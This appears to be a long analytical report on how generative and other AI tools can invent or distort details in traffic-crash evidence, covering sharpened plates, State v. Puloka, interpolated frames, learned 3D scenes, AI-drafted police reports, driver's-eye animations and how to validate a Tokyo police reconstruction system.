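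Making a restored image more realistic can make it less accurate, as a single pixel shows. Suppose the pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A method that averages makes it grey (0.5), and its squared error is always 0.25. A method that picks black or white at random is right half the time, but its average squared error is 0.5, twice as large. *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's article for defence lawyers, describes a similar result for image restoration in general, a 2024 proof that perfect realism comes with at least twice the unavoidable uncertainty.

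In traffic cases, this matters most for number plates. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) shows a plate on which AI zoom turned an R into an A and an M into an N, and made an 8 look like a B. In another example, it changed the direction of a person's gaze, the same detail that is in dispute with the cyclist. Several of the researchers work for Samsung, and they are concerned that phones now do some of this processing as they take the picture. They consider most of the added detail, such as crisper edges, harmless, but they see digital zoom and night photography as risky. A witness's phone picture of a crash at night may therefore already contain invented detail when the police receive it.

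*Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (2025) measures how often a program reads license plates correctly after their images are sharpened. The program got every character right on 85.2 per cent of clear images but only 2.2 per cent of low-resolution ones. With the best sharpening method and five images of each plate, it reached 42.3 per cent, so more than half the plates still had at least one wrong character. On footage from lower-resolution cameras, the best result was 23.5 per cent. The program got at least five characters right on up to 77.1 per cent of plates. Such a reading helps police who are searching for a car, but is dangerous if someone treats it as complete.

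Resch lists some visible signs of AI sharpening. Skin and cloth look waxy, text and logos change shape from one image to the next, and lines in the background pass behind a person and don't reappear on the other side. He also warns that slight processing may leave no signs.

### State v. Puloka

The best-known ruling on AI-sharpened video came from a murder trial in Washington State. In 2021 Joshua Puloka shot and killed three people outside a sports bar in the city of Des Moines. A bystander recorded about ten seconds of blurry iPhone video. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the defence argued that the video would show Puloka trying to calm things down and then having to shoot in self-defence. The original was already in evidence, but the defence also wanted the jury to see an enhanced version. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reports that the defence's expert had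 enhanced seven videos.

That expert was Brian Racherbaeumer, a filmmaker who had worked with video since 1993 and told the court he had no forensic training. He had used a Topaz Labs program to raise the video's resolution, sharpen the picture and smooth the edges of objects, then processed the result in Adobe Premiere Pro. He did not know which videos the company had used to train the AI or whether the AI was generative, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque.

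The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defence. He said that Topaz had produced about 16 times as many pixels as the original contained. That alone proves little, since bicubic enlargement to the same size would produce just as many. His stronger points were that objects had changed shape and colour, that the program had removed information as well as adding it, and that no forensic expert had reviewed its method.

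Fredericks also explained that the enhancement made proper analysis impossible. Compressed video stores some images whole and others mostly as changes from their neighbours, so a small object in one image may be partly left over from another. An analyst needs to know which images were stored whole, and the enhanced version no longer showed this.

Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024. Because the technique was new, the defence had to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepted it. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the judge defined this community as forensic video analysts. Resch adds that the judge did not count the wider video production industry, where such programs are common. Forensic analysts had not reviewed the Topaz tools, could not reproduce their results and did not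 generally accept them.

The judge also found the video unreliable as expert evidence. He wrote that it showed what the AI model "thinks" should be there and did not "show with integrity what actually happened". He expected it to confuse the issues and the eyewitness testimony, and to cause a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about the software, according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024). The ruling did limited harm to the defence, because its other expert could work from the original recording.

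The trial went ahead with the original video. KING 5's *Man who killed 3 people outside Des Moines sports bar sentenced* reports that the jury convicted Puloka on 3 May 2024 and that he received life in prison without parole on 21 June. When Resch wrote his article, no appeal court had reversed the ruling on the video, and no published American decision had approved generative enhancement as trial evidence.

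One trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, including Japanese ones, and an expert who understood the software might have done better. But most of the judge's reasons would also apply to a police system whose maker keeps its methods secret. The defence offered this video, so investigators may have to examine AI-enhanced footage from drivers and insurers as well as their own.

### Images inserted between real ones

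Some software makes jerky footage smoother by adding images. To turn 15 images per second into 60, it inserts three between each real pair. Simple programs work out how far each patch of the picture moved and place it part of the way along, while generative ones draw the new images from patterns learned in training. Both usually produce smooth motion, but a collision changes motion abruptly. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 93 cm between two images taken a fifteenth of a second apart. If it hits a cyclist within that distance, the camera did not record where, but the inserted images will either show contact at a particular place or show none.

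Inserted images can also make a speed look more certain than it is. Suppose a car covers 10 metres in ten intervals of the original footage, or 0.67 seconds. Its calculated speed is 54 km/h, but a timing error of one interval means it could be anywhere from 49 to 60 km/h. An analyst who receives a version with 60 images per second, and doesn't know that some were inserted, would allow for an error of only a sixtieth of a second and report 53 to 55 km/h. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the footage proves speeding, because the original timing allows for a speed of 49 km/h.

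Signs of inserted images include double edges, smeared wheel spokes and clock digits that blur together. A more reliable sign is a file with more images per second than the camera can record. There seem to be no tests of how far these programs misplace vehicles in real crash footage, so investigators have no published error rate to apply.

### New camera angles from learned 3D scenes

A point cloud has holes wherever the laser did not reach. Newer methods produce a continuous scene that looks like film footage from any angle, and they can fill these holes without anyone noticing.

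A neural radiance field is a neural network that stores one scene. For any point in the scene and any viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density, which determines how much light the point blocks. To draw a pixel, the software follows a line from the camera into the scene and adds up the points along it:

*pixel colour = sum of (share of light that gets past the nearer points × share this point blocks × colour of this point)*

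It compares the drawn pixels with real photographs taken from known positions, adjusts the network to reduce the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. Gaussian splatting uses the same kind of comparison, but instead of a network it adjusts the positions, sizes, colours and opacity of millions of soft blobs. It draws new views much faster.

In training, these methods adjust the scene to match the photographs. Where many photographs overlap, only something close to the real street will match all of them, so views from nearby positions can be very accurate. But if no photograph shows the pavement side of the van, the software can put anything there without changing the match, and nothing in the method would correct it.

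The cyclist is harder to reconstruct than the van. Both methods in their basic form assume that nothing moves, and a mapping vehicle that drove past months earlier would have recorded neither the van nor the cyclist. The only record of the cyclist is a small, flat image from one side. To show the cyclist from the driver's seat, the software would have to fill in the other side using a stock figure or a model trained on other cyclists.

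When the viewpoint is too far from those in the photographs, the picture often contains patches of fog, floating specks or surfaces that stretch as the viewer moves. Some newer programs use generative AI to paint over these flaws, which makes the picture more convincing but removes a useful warning that it may be unreliable. No report so far connects Tokyo's system with either method.

### Descriptions of video

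A written account of a moment that nothing recorded can contain as many invented details as a picture. A language model trained on many accident reports might well write "the cyclist emerged without looking" even if nothing recorded where the cyclist was looking.

The closest measurement comes from police body-camera footage. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) gave four AI systems 27 public recordings from 16 British police forces, totalling 118 minutes. The systems had to list events, such as a search or an arrest, with start and end times. Another AI model then judged whether the recording supported each event. The researchers' own system did best, with 13.6 per cent of its reported events judged unsupported, compared with 14.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29.5 per cent for the worst system, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni.

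The researchers also counted partly supported and uncertain events as unsupported, so not all of these events were inventions. People checked a sample of 100 events and classed 25 as unsupported, 15 of which had no support at all. If that proportion of unsupported events held for every system, about 8 per cent of the best system's events and 18 per cent of the worst system's would have no support at all. The AI judge agreed with the people on 96 of the 100 events.

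Many street cameras record no sound, but the system had almost the same share of unsupported events, 13.9 per cent, when the researchers ran a version without audio. That version was worse overall at detecting events. All the systems did worse on recordings longer than five minutes than on those shorter than two. None of the footage was chosen to represent ordinary police work or crashes, and video from a fixed camera above a junction might be easier to describe than video from a camera on a running officer's chest.

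Newer models still make simple visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 per cent when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every try. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The test used questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the models would make fewer mistakes on an average picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses in visual tasks that people find easy.

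Inconsistency may be a bigger problem for a police force than the average error. If the model detects two pedestrians at the crossing on one run and three on the next, an officer who runs it only once won't see the discrepancy.

### Police reports drafted by AI

American police already use language models to draft reports, usually from body camera audio. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) says that a small but growing number of Michigan departments do this.

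The most famous error is from Heber City, Utah, where a draft report in December 2025 said an officer had turned into a frog. According to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. An account in the AI Incident Database attributes the error to a Harry Potter film and also mentions a magic book that granted wishes, though it may concern a different report.

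Invented details are more worrying when they are plausible than when they are absurd. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes a trial tool that wrote witness statements from interviews. It added that "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described the woman. An officer could easily read past that sentence, and would catch the error only by remembering the interview or listening to it again.

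Drafts also leave things out. EFF, an American digital rights group, quotes a deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, who noticed that drafts made from audio miss whatever an officer saw but did not say aloud. At a crash scene, that could include tyre marks. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* describes a study of police in Manchester, New Hampshire, which found that the software saved no time because officers had to remove irrelevant material, correct mistakes and add missing facts. This is partly reassuring, since it means those officers checked the drafts.

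Supervisors would have trouble knowing which reports need extra care. In a study described by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, 92 senior officers with an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports read a set of 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with AI. The officers were no better than chance at identifying the ones drafted with AI.

Axon (2024), the company behind the widely used program Draft One, reports a double-blind study of report quality and two studies of racial bias. The bias studies found no statistically significant difference between races in mistakes, omissions or incriminating words. Axon has also adjusted the model to discourage speculation. These precautions are sensible, but finding no difference between races does not show how common mistakes are. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes another system, which relies on officers to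 review each draft, and reports promising feedback from a pilot with 326 agencies. User feedback is weak evidence of accuracy, because officers cannot report invented sentences that they failed to notice.

Axon also points to its audit log, but an EFF investigation found that Draft One keeps neither the first draft nor later versions. Once the officer has pasted the text into a report and closed the window, nobody can tell which sentences came from the AI.

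### Systems with less room to invent

A system that only detects vehicles, measures their positions and draws them on a map avoids most of these problems. It represents the cyclist only as coordinates, so it doesn't generate a face, gaze or intention. If Tokyo's system does no more than this, DeGeurin's warning about generative AI would hardly apply to it.

Such a system can still make serious errors, such as missing the cyclist, confusing them with another cyclist or placing a truck 4 metres from its true position. The police can measure these errors on test footage and include them in the error range. They have no comparable way to put an error range on an invented detail, such as a glance over the shoulder.

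Reconstructions by people also contain unrecorded details, such as an untested friction coefficient or a point of impact taken from the driver's memory. An officer who draws a straight line behind the van makes the same assumption as a tracker. An investigator's assumptions are often easier to question than a neural network's, because the investigator can name them and repeat the calculation with different ones, but they lose this advantage if nobody wrote them down.

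Banning generative tools from investigations altogether would also be a mistake. After a hit-and-run, a sharpened image of a license plate with five correct characters could cut the list of possible cars from many thousands to a few, which officers could then check for damage and paint. A wrong guess at this stage wastes time and may bring police to an innocent person's door, but the case would rest on evidence from the damaged car, so the sharpened image would never need to go before a judge.

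### Safeguards for each kind of invention

| Source of invented detail | What to keep | What to show | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | The original file | The original beside the sharpened image | Shrink the sharpened image and compare it with the original |
| Inserted images | Every original image and its time | Only real images when measuring speed | Compare the number of images with the original |
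| Filled-in paths | The last and next real sightings | A gap, or a shaded band for the possible positions | Recalculate with other limits on speed and swerving |
| Learned 3D scenes | All photographs and camera positions | Blank areas where no camera saw | Leave out some photographs and try to redraw them |
| Report text | Every draft and the officer's changes | A link from each sentence to its evidence | Watch the footage, including the parts with no link |

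The shrinking test catches only some errors. *HalluGen* (2025) distinguishes invented detail that contradicts the recording from invented detail that fits it but is still wrong. If a sharpened plate doesn't match the blurred original when shrunk, the sharpening has failed, but a match doesn't prove the plate is right, because a different plate might match just as well. Running a generative program several times can help, because a character that changes between runs did not come from the recording. A character that stays the same may still be wrong, since every run draws on the same training.

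Keeping the original is simple for a street camera but harder for a phone that alters the picture as it takes it. Masud and colleagues propose that the phone save a small 180-kilobyte file with each picture, from which anyone can later recover a close approximation of the unaltered image. An earlier method by some of the same researchers stores a map of the pixels that AI may have invented. Neither method helps with pictures from phones that did not save the extra data.

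Software can also leave a gap when it is unsure. Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan (2026), in *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble*, describe an entry to a plate-reading competition that gave two points for a correct character, took one away for a wrong one and gave nothing for a blank. Under those rules, a guess pays off only if its chance of being right is above a certain level:

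*minimum confidence = penalty for a wrong answer ÷ (penalty + reward for a right one)*

For the competition, the threshold is a third, and the researchers set their program to leave a blank when its confidence is below 0.33. Police should be far more cautious. If they consider a wrong character nine times as harmful as a correct one is useful, the program should answer only when it is at least 90 per cent sure. This works only if its confidence is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten of the characters it rates at 90 per cent are correct.

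The police need to record the exact version of the software, its settings and the order of the steps so that another expert can reproduce the result. Resch advises defence lawyers to ask for all of these, and to ask whether anyone tried other settings and why they chose this output. Generative programs often start from random numbers, so the record should also include the starting number. A program that runs only on its maker's servers may change or disappear before the trial, so the police have good reason to keep their own copy.

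Linking sentences to footage would help with written reports. Mustafa and Husain give every event a start and end time so that a reviewer can go straight to it. But they warn that a link can make a wrong statement look as if someone has checked it, and they did not test whether reviewers catch more errors this way. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* recommends that police also list a draft containing invented evidence among the unused material in a case, even if they corrected the error before the witness statement was final.

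A link can't point to something the draft left out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI in legal work, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. After a crash, an officer could watch the footage and write a short list of events before opening the AI's draft. If the officer noted that the cyclist disappeared behind a van for a second, but the draft describes an unbroken ride, the officer knows which sentence to remove.

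## Showing the crash from a driver's or pedestrian's viewpoint

After a fatal crash, the case against the driver often depends on whether they could have seen the victim in time to stop. Tuoi Tre News describes overhead, driver's and pedestrian's views that would let the Tokyo police examine this on a screen. Software can draw the overhead view mostly from measured and inferred positions. The driver's and pedestrian's views also depend on where the person's eyes were, how much light reached them and where the person was looking, and usually nobody recorded these details.

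### What prosecutors have to prove

Under Japanese law, a driver who kills or injures someone by failing to take the care that driving requires can go to prison for up to seven years. To establish negligence, prosecutors must prove that the driver could have foreseen the harm and avoided it by taking proper care.

The second part can decide a case even when the driver was careless. In January 2003, Japan's Supreme Court acquitted a taxi driver who had entered a junction with poor visibility at 30 to 40 km/h, without slowing for a flashing yellow light. A car coming from the side at about 70 km/h hit the taxi, and a passenger died. The taxi driver should have slowed down, but the court found reasonable doubt about whether even a speed of 10 to 15 km/h would have prevented the collision.

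Where the crash happened also matters. At a marked crossing without signals, drivers must approach slowly enough to stop unless it is clear that nobody is about to cross. A parked van that hides the kerb is therefore a reason to slow down, so a simulation showing that the driver could not see past it may help the prosecution.

### Whether the driver could have stopped

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on a street with a 50 km/h limit and no crossing. The distance a car needs to stop is:

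*stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × friction × gravity)*

A car's stopping distance is the distance it travels before it starts to brake plus its braking distance. With a reaction time of one second and a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 37 metres from 60 km/h. The table shows what happens if the pedestrian comes into view when the front of the car is 35 or 25 metres away.

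| Car's speed | Pedestrian visible from 35 m | Pedestrian visible from 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | Stops 7 m short | Hits the pedestrian at 23 km/h |
| 60 km/h | Hits the pedestrian at 18 km/h | Hits the pedestrian at 46 km/h |

If the driver was travelling at 60 km/h and the visible distance was 35 metres, the speeding caused the collision, because a driver at the limit would have stopped in time. If the visible distance was 25 metres, a driver at the limit would have hit the pedestrian too. Prosecutors could still argue that the pedestrian would have survived an impact at half the speed, but that is a medical question and harder to prove.

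The result is almost as sensitive to the reaction time. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds can stop from 60 km/h in 33 metres, avoiding the pedestrian at 35 metres despite speeding. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds needs 35 metres even at 50 km/h. The one-second figure is an assumption about a typical driver, and investigators cannot measure how quickly this driver would have reacted. Friction matters less. A coefficient of 0.6 instead of 0.7 adds 2 to 3 metres to the stopping distance, and investigators can test the friction on the same road.

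### Where the eyes were

Simple geometry gives the distance from which the driver could see past the van. Imagine a line along the side of the van that faces the traffic, extended down the road:

*visible distance = gap between van and pedestrian × (1 + driver's distance from the line ÷ pedestrian's distance from the line)*

The driver's eyes are on the traffic side of the line, and the pedestrian's head is on the kerb side. If the driver's eyes are 2 metres from the line and the pedestrian is 5 metres beyond the front of the van, the driver can see a head 31 cm behind the line from 37 metres away, and a head 45 cm behind it from 27 metres. The front of a car is about 2 metres ahead of the driver's eyes, so the car is about 35 or 25 metres from the pedestrian, as in the table's two cases. Moving the pedestrian's head 14 cm, roughly its own width, therefore changes whether a driver at the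 speed limit could have stopped.

Few reconstructions can place a person that precisely. Gawroński and Czajewski's method was typically off by about 90 cm even for nearby vehicles, and a half-metre error in the car's sideways position would change the visible distance by about 6 metres. A walking pedestrian covers 14 cm in a tenth of a second, so the software has to check the line of sight at every instant.

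Eye height affects what a person can see over an obstacle. Suppose a parked car is 1.5 metres high and 20 metres away, with a pedestrian 5 metres beyond it. A truck driver whose eyes are 2.5 metres above the road can see any part of the pedestrian above 1.25 metres. A car driver with eyes at 1.2 metres can see only what is above about 1.6 metres, so a pedestrian 1.5 metres tall would be hidden. Investigators can measure eye height by seating the driver in the same model of car, but they may have to assume the seat position if the crash or the rescuers moved the seat. They also have to assume that the driver was sitting up straight.

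Roof pillars are easy to measure, but a simulation can easily misrepresent how much they hide. A pillar 10 cm wide and 70 cm from one eye hides a strip 5 metres wide from that eye at a distance of 35 metres. But a driver's eyes are about 6.5 cm apart, and each can see part of what the pillar hides from the other, so the strip hidden from both is only about 1.8 metres wide. A simulation with a single virtual camera exaggerates the blind spot, and one that leaves out the pillars removes it. Drivers can also lean to look round a pillar, though a pedestrian on a collision course can stay behind it for several seconds if the car and the pedestrian both keep a steady speed and direction. Mirrors also hide part of the road, and what they reflect depends on how the driver had set them.

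To show a pedestrian's viewpoint, investigators can take the victim's height from medical records, but they may have to guess which way the head was turned. If the driver could see the pedestrian's eyes, the pedestrian could also see the driver's, although either or both may have been looking elsewhere.

### What a screen changes

People judge distance partly by how large things look, and a screen can easily show them at the wrong size. A monitor 60 cm wide fills about 53 degrees of the view of someone sitting 60 cm away. If the software squeezes 90 degrees of the scene onto it, a pedestrian 35 metres away in the middle of the picture appears at half the natural size, as if 70 metres away. To someone watching from 3 metres away, the pedestrian appears at a tenth of the natural size. The software can correct for this, but only for one seat in the courtroom at a time. A virtual-reality headset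 gives every viewer the same picture at the right size.

Darkness is harder to reproduce. A security camera can collect light for longer than the eye does and amplify the signal, so a pedestrian in dark clothes may be clearer in the footage than they were to the driver. But a camera set for bright headlights may lose detail in the shadows that a person could have seen. Light from oncoming headlights also scatters inside the driver's eyes and hides whatever is near the headlights, an effect that gets worse with age. Ordinary screens are not bright enough to reproduce this glare for a judge.

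Japanese standards require dipped headlights to show an obstacle 40 metres ahead, only 3 metres more than the stopping distance from 60 km/h in the example. Whether this driver could see this pedestrian at that distance depends on the pedestrian's clothing, the street lights and the background. Investigators can measure the brightness of each on a similar night, with the same type of car and similar clothes. If they only adjust the simulated scene until it looks right, its brightness is an assumption. Officers already test visibility at the site with human observers in real darkness, but everyone taking part knows where the pedestrian will be, so the test is likely to overestimate the distance at which an unsuspecting driver would have noticed the pedestrian.

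Attention usually leaves no trace unless a camera faced the driver or phone records show a message at that moment. An animation can also hide the reasons for a slow reaction. Visual Expert, a website about human perception, discusses an animated collision between a truck and a small car that had stopped in the roadway. The truck driver would not have expected a stationary car there, and its small size would have made its distance and speed harder to judge, but viewers would not notice either problem from the animation.

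### How animations affect judgments

Animations can help people remember evidence. *Computer-generated exhibits on trial* (Norris, 2012) describes a 1999 experiment by Linda Morell in which four groups of mock jurors received expert testimony with different visual aids. Two weeks later, the two groups that had seen a computer animation remembered significantly more than those that had seen only diagrams or other visual aids.

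Animations can also make people believe something physically implausible. In 1997, Saul Kassin and Megan Dunn gave mock jurors a case in which a man had either fallen or jumped from a roof. His body lay either 5 to 10 feet (1.5 to 3 metres) from the building, which suggested a fall, or 20 to 25 feet (6 to 7.6 metres) away, which suggested a jump. An animation that agreed with the physical evidence made the jurors' judgments more accurate. When the animation contradicted the evidence, a significant number of participants accepted that a man who slipped could have landed 20 to 25 feet away. A crash animation could likewise persuade people that a vehicle made a physically impossible swerve.

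*The Propensity Effect*, by Roese, Fessel and colleagues (2006), reports the experiment most relevant to negligence. It concerns hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was once the outcome is known. According to the University of Illinois' *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say*, the participants were 117 undergraduates and the two animations came from real court cases. A 19-second animation showed a car overtaking a truck and hitting another truck head-on, and an 11-second one showed a truck avoiding a slow vehicle and hitting a bus.

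Some students watched an animation of the incident, while others received text and diagrams. Within each group, only some learned how it ended. Those who knew about the crash had to ignore it and estimate how likely a crash had seemed beforehand. They gave higher estimates than students who had not seen the ending, and the gap was more than twice as large with animations as with text and diagrams. A judge deciding what a driver could have foreseen faces much the same task.

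Stopping the animation before the impact can create a different problem. Students who watched until just before the crash were more confident that it would happen than those who had seen the whole thing. The researchers found this "propensity effect" only when the clip stopped close to the crash. *The Visualization Trap* (Roese and Vohs, 2010) reports that the effect disappeared when people paged through still pictures of the same events at their own pace. Both animations showed the road from above, so the results apply most directly to Tokyo's overhead view. That view also shows vehicles and movements that the drivers may have been unable to see.

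### How the viewpoint affects blame

Changing only the viewpoint can change whom people blame for a crash. For *The Influence of Angle of View on Perceptions of Culpability* (2013), the psychologist Gareth Norris showed people an animated collision between two cars from above, from the front or from inside a car. The viewpoint significantly affected how they assigned blame but not how they estimated speed. In *Computer-generated images influence trial results*, he explains that people who saw the crash from above were more likely to blame one driver, while those who saw it from inside a car tended to blame the other. The experiment cannot show which group judged more fairly.

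Anger may also affect how much viewpoint changes people's judgment of a driver, and fatal crashes make many people angry. *The impact of visual perspective and anger on the actor-observer bias* reports that people who saw an incident from the car behind rated the offending driver as riskier than did people who saw it from that driver's own position, but only if the incident had made them angry.

A driver's-eye view can help the defence as well as the prosecution. Norris (2012) describes the American case *Connecticut v. Murtha*, in which a police officer stood trial for shooting a suspect during a car chase. The defence combined real footage from another patrol car with a short animation showing the approaching vehicle from the officer's position. The jury acquitted him, though nobody can tell how much the animation contributed.

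In *Bringing the Jury to the Scene of the Crime*, Reichherzer, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) tested virtual reality with a staged fatal hit-and-run in a car park. Thirty adults heard short statements from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Half then explored a laser-scanned copy of the scene with a headset for up to five minutes, and half looked at 32 still images. Of the 15 people with headsets, 13 chose the more serious charge, death by dangerous driving, compared with 7 of the 15 who saw the stills. The rest chose death by driving without due care.

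Headset users correctly placed 50 per cent of the evidence items from vivid memory, compared with 38 per cent for the other group. They rated the effort of understanding the space at 2 on a nine-point scale, while the others rated it at 7. A skin sensor showed no significant difference in emotional arousal, so the harsher verdicts were probably not due to shock.

However, only the headset users could sit in the driver's seat. Six of them commented that this view had influenced their verdict, and one concluded that the driver's claim not to have seen the victim was "likely false". The researchers had placed the car where an eyewitness reported seeing it, so these participants were testing the driver's claim against a view that depended on another person's account.

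The study's groups were small, and it cannot separate the effect of the headset from that of the driver's view. If neither had any effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The case was fictional and deliberately ambiguous, so there was no correct verdict to compare the participants' verdicts with. The researchers present the more consistent verdicts as an advantage, but a shared view can also lead everyone to the same mistake.

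### Whether this applies to Japanese judges

None of these animation experiments tested Japanese judges, who differ from mock jurors in important ways. Norris (2014) points out in *The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making* that mock jurors are not accountable for their decisions and that a real trial contains much more evidence than an animation. Participants in the headset study each decided alone, without the discussion a real jury would have.

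In Japan, professional judges alone decide ordinary negligent driving cases. In the most serious cases, such as dangerous driving causing death, six lay judges normally sit with three professionals. They deliberate together, and the court gives written reasons, which should make it easier to spot a conclusion that rests only on a convincing picture.

Legal training does not remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which researchers told a randomly chosen group of professional judges the outcome of a case and withheld it from the rest. Those who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. The exact figures from student experiments probably do not apply to Japanese courts, but it would be unwise to assume the bias disappears there.

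### Showing more than one possibility

Since a driver's-eye view depends on many assumptions, investigators should show several versions. For the pedestrian and the van, they could put the four cases from the table side by side. Judges would see one car that stops and three that don't, and could ask which evidence supports each case. A single animation of the car at 60 km/h with a visible distance of 35 metres would make it look as if the speeding caused the collision, even if the evidence was also consistent with 25 metres.

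There is some evidence that this helps. Roese and Vohs (2012) report that encouraging people to consider other explanations for an outcome can reduce hindsight bias, but Norris (2014) finds that such attempts have had only a minimal effect. Even so, side-by-side versions are useful because they show what is in dispute.

Showing the crash from several viewpoints is also better than showing it from one, though judges should be able to replay the views in any order. *Order Effects in Animated Sequences of Computer-Generated Evidence (CGE)* (2013) tested a road accident shown from three viewpoints and found that the order sometimes affected people's judgments, but not uniformly. No order is therefore obviously neutral.

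The error range should appear in the picture itself. In the overhead view, the software can shade the stretch of road between 25 and 35 metres and draw every position of the pedestrian that fits the evidence. In the driver's view, it can show two still images, for the earliest and latest moments at which the pedestrian might have come into view. A caption should list the eye height, reaction time and friction, and mark each as measured or assumed. A plain grey figure would be less misleading than a lifelike one with an invented face and gaze, particularly if the surroundings come from a learned 3D scene.

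Any video should run at normal speed, because slow motion gives viewers more time to react than the driver had. It should also start well before the danger appears. Norris quotes a proposal by Dilich and colleagues for a "foresight diagram", which shows how little the driver knew when the threat first became apparent. For the van, the diagram would show the view from the driver's seat with no pedestrian in it. Judges should see this before they see the collision.

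## Testing the system before it is used in cases

A fair test runs the system on crashes and drives whose true speeds and positions were independently recorded, then compares its estimates with those records. Neither Tuoi Tre News nor DeGeurin describes how Tokyo's police will test the system, and the police do not appear to have published a test plan by early December 2026. They have about seven months between the first trials and full operation, which is long enough for hundreds of staged drives but too short to collect many fatal crashes.

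### Staged drives and crashes

In *A Reproducible Videogrammetric Methodology for Kinematic Reconstruction of Road Accidents*, Kokalarov, Georgiev and colleagues (2026) recommend controlled recordings that cover a range of speeds, braking, camera positions and obstructions. They argue that ordinary manoeuvres can test much of the measurement without a collision, while a staged impact would also show whether the method finds the point of contact.

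In Tokyo, officers could drive a car with precise satellite positioning past existing street cameras. They could brake hard in front of some cameras and pass behind a parked van at others. Motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians should follow similar routes, because most people killed in the city's traffic accidents are on foot or on two wheels.

Staged crashes are expensive, and few organisations can run them. Kokalarov and colleagues have no access to a crash-test facility. But laboratories already crash cars for safety ratings, and the police could set up ordinary street cameras at some of those tests. A dozen crashes would be enough to show whether the tracker tends to lose the vehicles at the moment of impact, though far too few to establish an error rate.

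The recorded speeds also have to be much more accurate than the system under test. *Blind Field Validation of Passive Acoustic Vehicle-Speed Estimation* (2026), which tests a way of calculating a vehicle's speed from its sound, used a satellite receiver for some of its drives and gives the receiver's speed accuracy as a few metres per second, or roughly 10 km/h. Police could not use such a receiver to check a system that is supposed to be accurate to 3 km/h.

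The pickup truck tests by Iuliani and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell whether the calculated speed or the recorded speed is wrong. They recorded the truck's true speed only to the nearest mile per hour. On one pass the recorded speed was 31 mph, but 22 of the 23 speeds calculated from video were 2 to 4 mph lower. The same road measurements gave smaller errors on most other passes, so the truck was probably going slower than recorded.

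### Operators who do not know the answers

An operator who knows that a car was travelling at 50 km/h may click on slightly different parts of the tyre until the result is close to 50, even without intending to cheat. To guard against this in the acoustic study, the researchers fixed their method and its thresholds, processed the whole highway recording and froze the list of accepted results before they measured the true speeds from video. The person who marked the tyres in that video did not know the acoustic results.

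In Tokyo, the supplier would hand over a fixed version of the software, and the operators would submit every speed, position and error range before another team released the true values. The test speeds should vary unpredictably. Iuliani and colleagues had their truck pass at about 30 mph every time, so even an analyst who never saw the records could soon have guessed the speed.

Human analysts have taken tests like this, but few results have been published. In the Netherlands Forensic Institute's 2023 exercise, Iuliani and colleagues calculated two speeds. Both were within 4 km/h of the true speed, and both error ranges included it. Iuliani and colleagues report only their own results, not those of the other examiners.

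In Britain, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's notification 02-2024* (2024) describes a number of referrals after examiners got unsatisfactory results in a proficiency test on calculating speed from video. Some organisations stopped doing this work, at least for a time. The Regulator gives no scores and notes that such tests can be deliberately harder than routine cases, so the failure rate in real investigations is unknown.

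Tests with instrumented cars are more encouraging. For *Speed Analysis from Video* (2021), researchers used three cameras to film a car at several known speeds. One camera had a constant frame rate, and the speeds calculated from its video closely matched those recorded by the car's own instruments. The other two had variable frame rates, though one varied only slightly.

*Speed Analysis from Video* also describes a 2008 analysis of a staged rollover in which two analysts' positions for the vehicle differed by less than an inch (2.5 cm) in 96 per cent of cases. That is close agreement for a violent event, but analysts who use the same survey and camera position will share any error in them, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with an independent measurement.

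Simulated data have a similar weakness. Kokalarov and colleagues generated 2,000 artificial motorcycle tracks with known braking times, and their method's 95 per cent range included the correct time in 95.5 per cent of them. They then applied the method to a real collision and calculated that the motorcycle was travelling at 111.2 ± 3.0 km/h on a road with a 60 km/h limit.

They do not claim that this range covers every error, because they had no timestamp for each image and no independent check of the camera calibration. They assumed that the camera recorded 15 images per second. A second camera at the same site, also nominally recording 15, appears to have averaged about 14.1. If the first camera had also averaged 14.1, the true speed would have been about 104 km/h, well outside the stated range. The rider would still have been far above the limit, but in a closer case the same error could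 reverse the conclusion.

### Real cases alongside ordinary inspections

Staged drives are tidier than real cases, where the camera may be dirty and nobody knows in advance which vehicle matters. The police should also run the system on real crashes while officers carry out the usual on-site inspection. The team running the system and the officers at the scene should each write down their results before seeing the other's.

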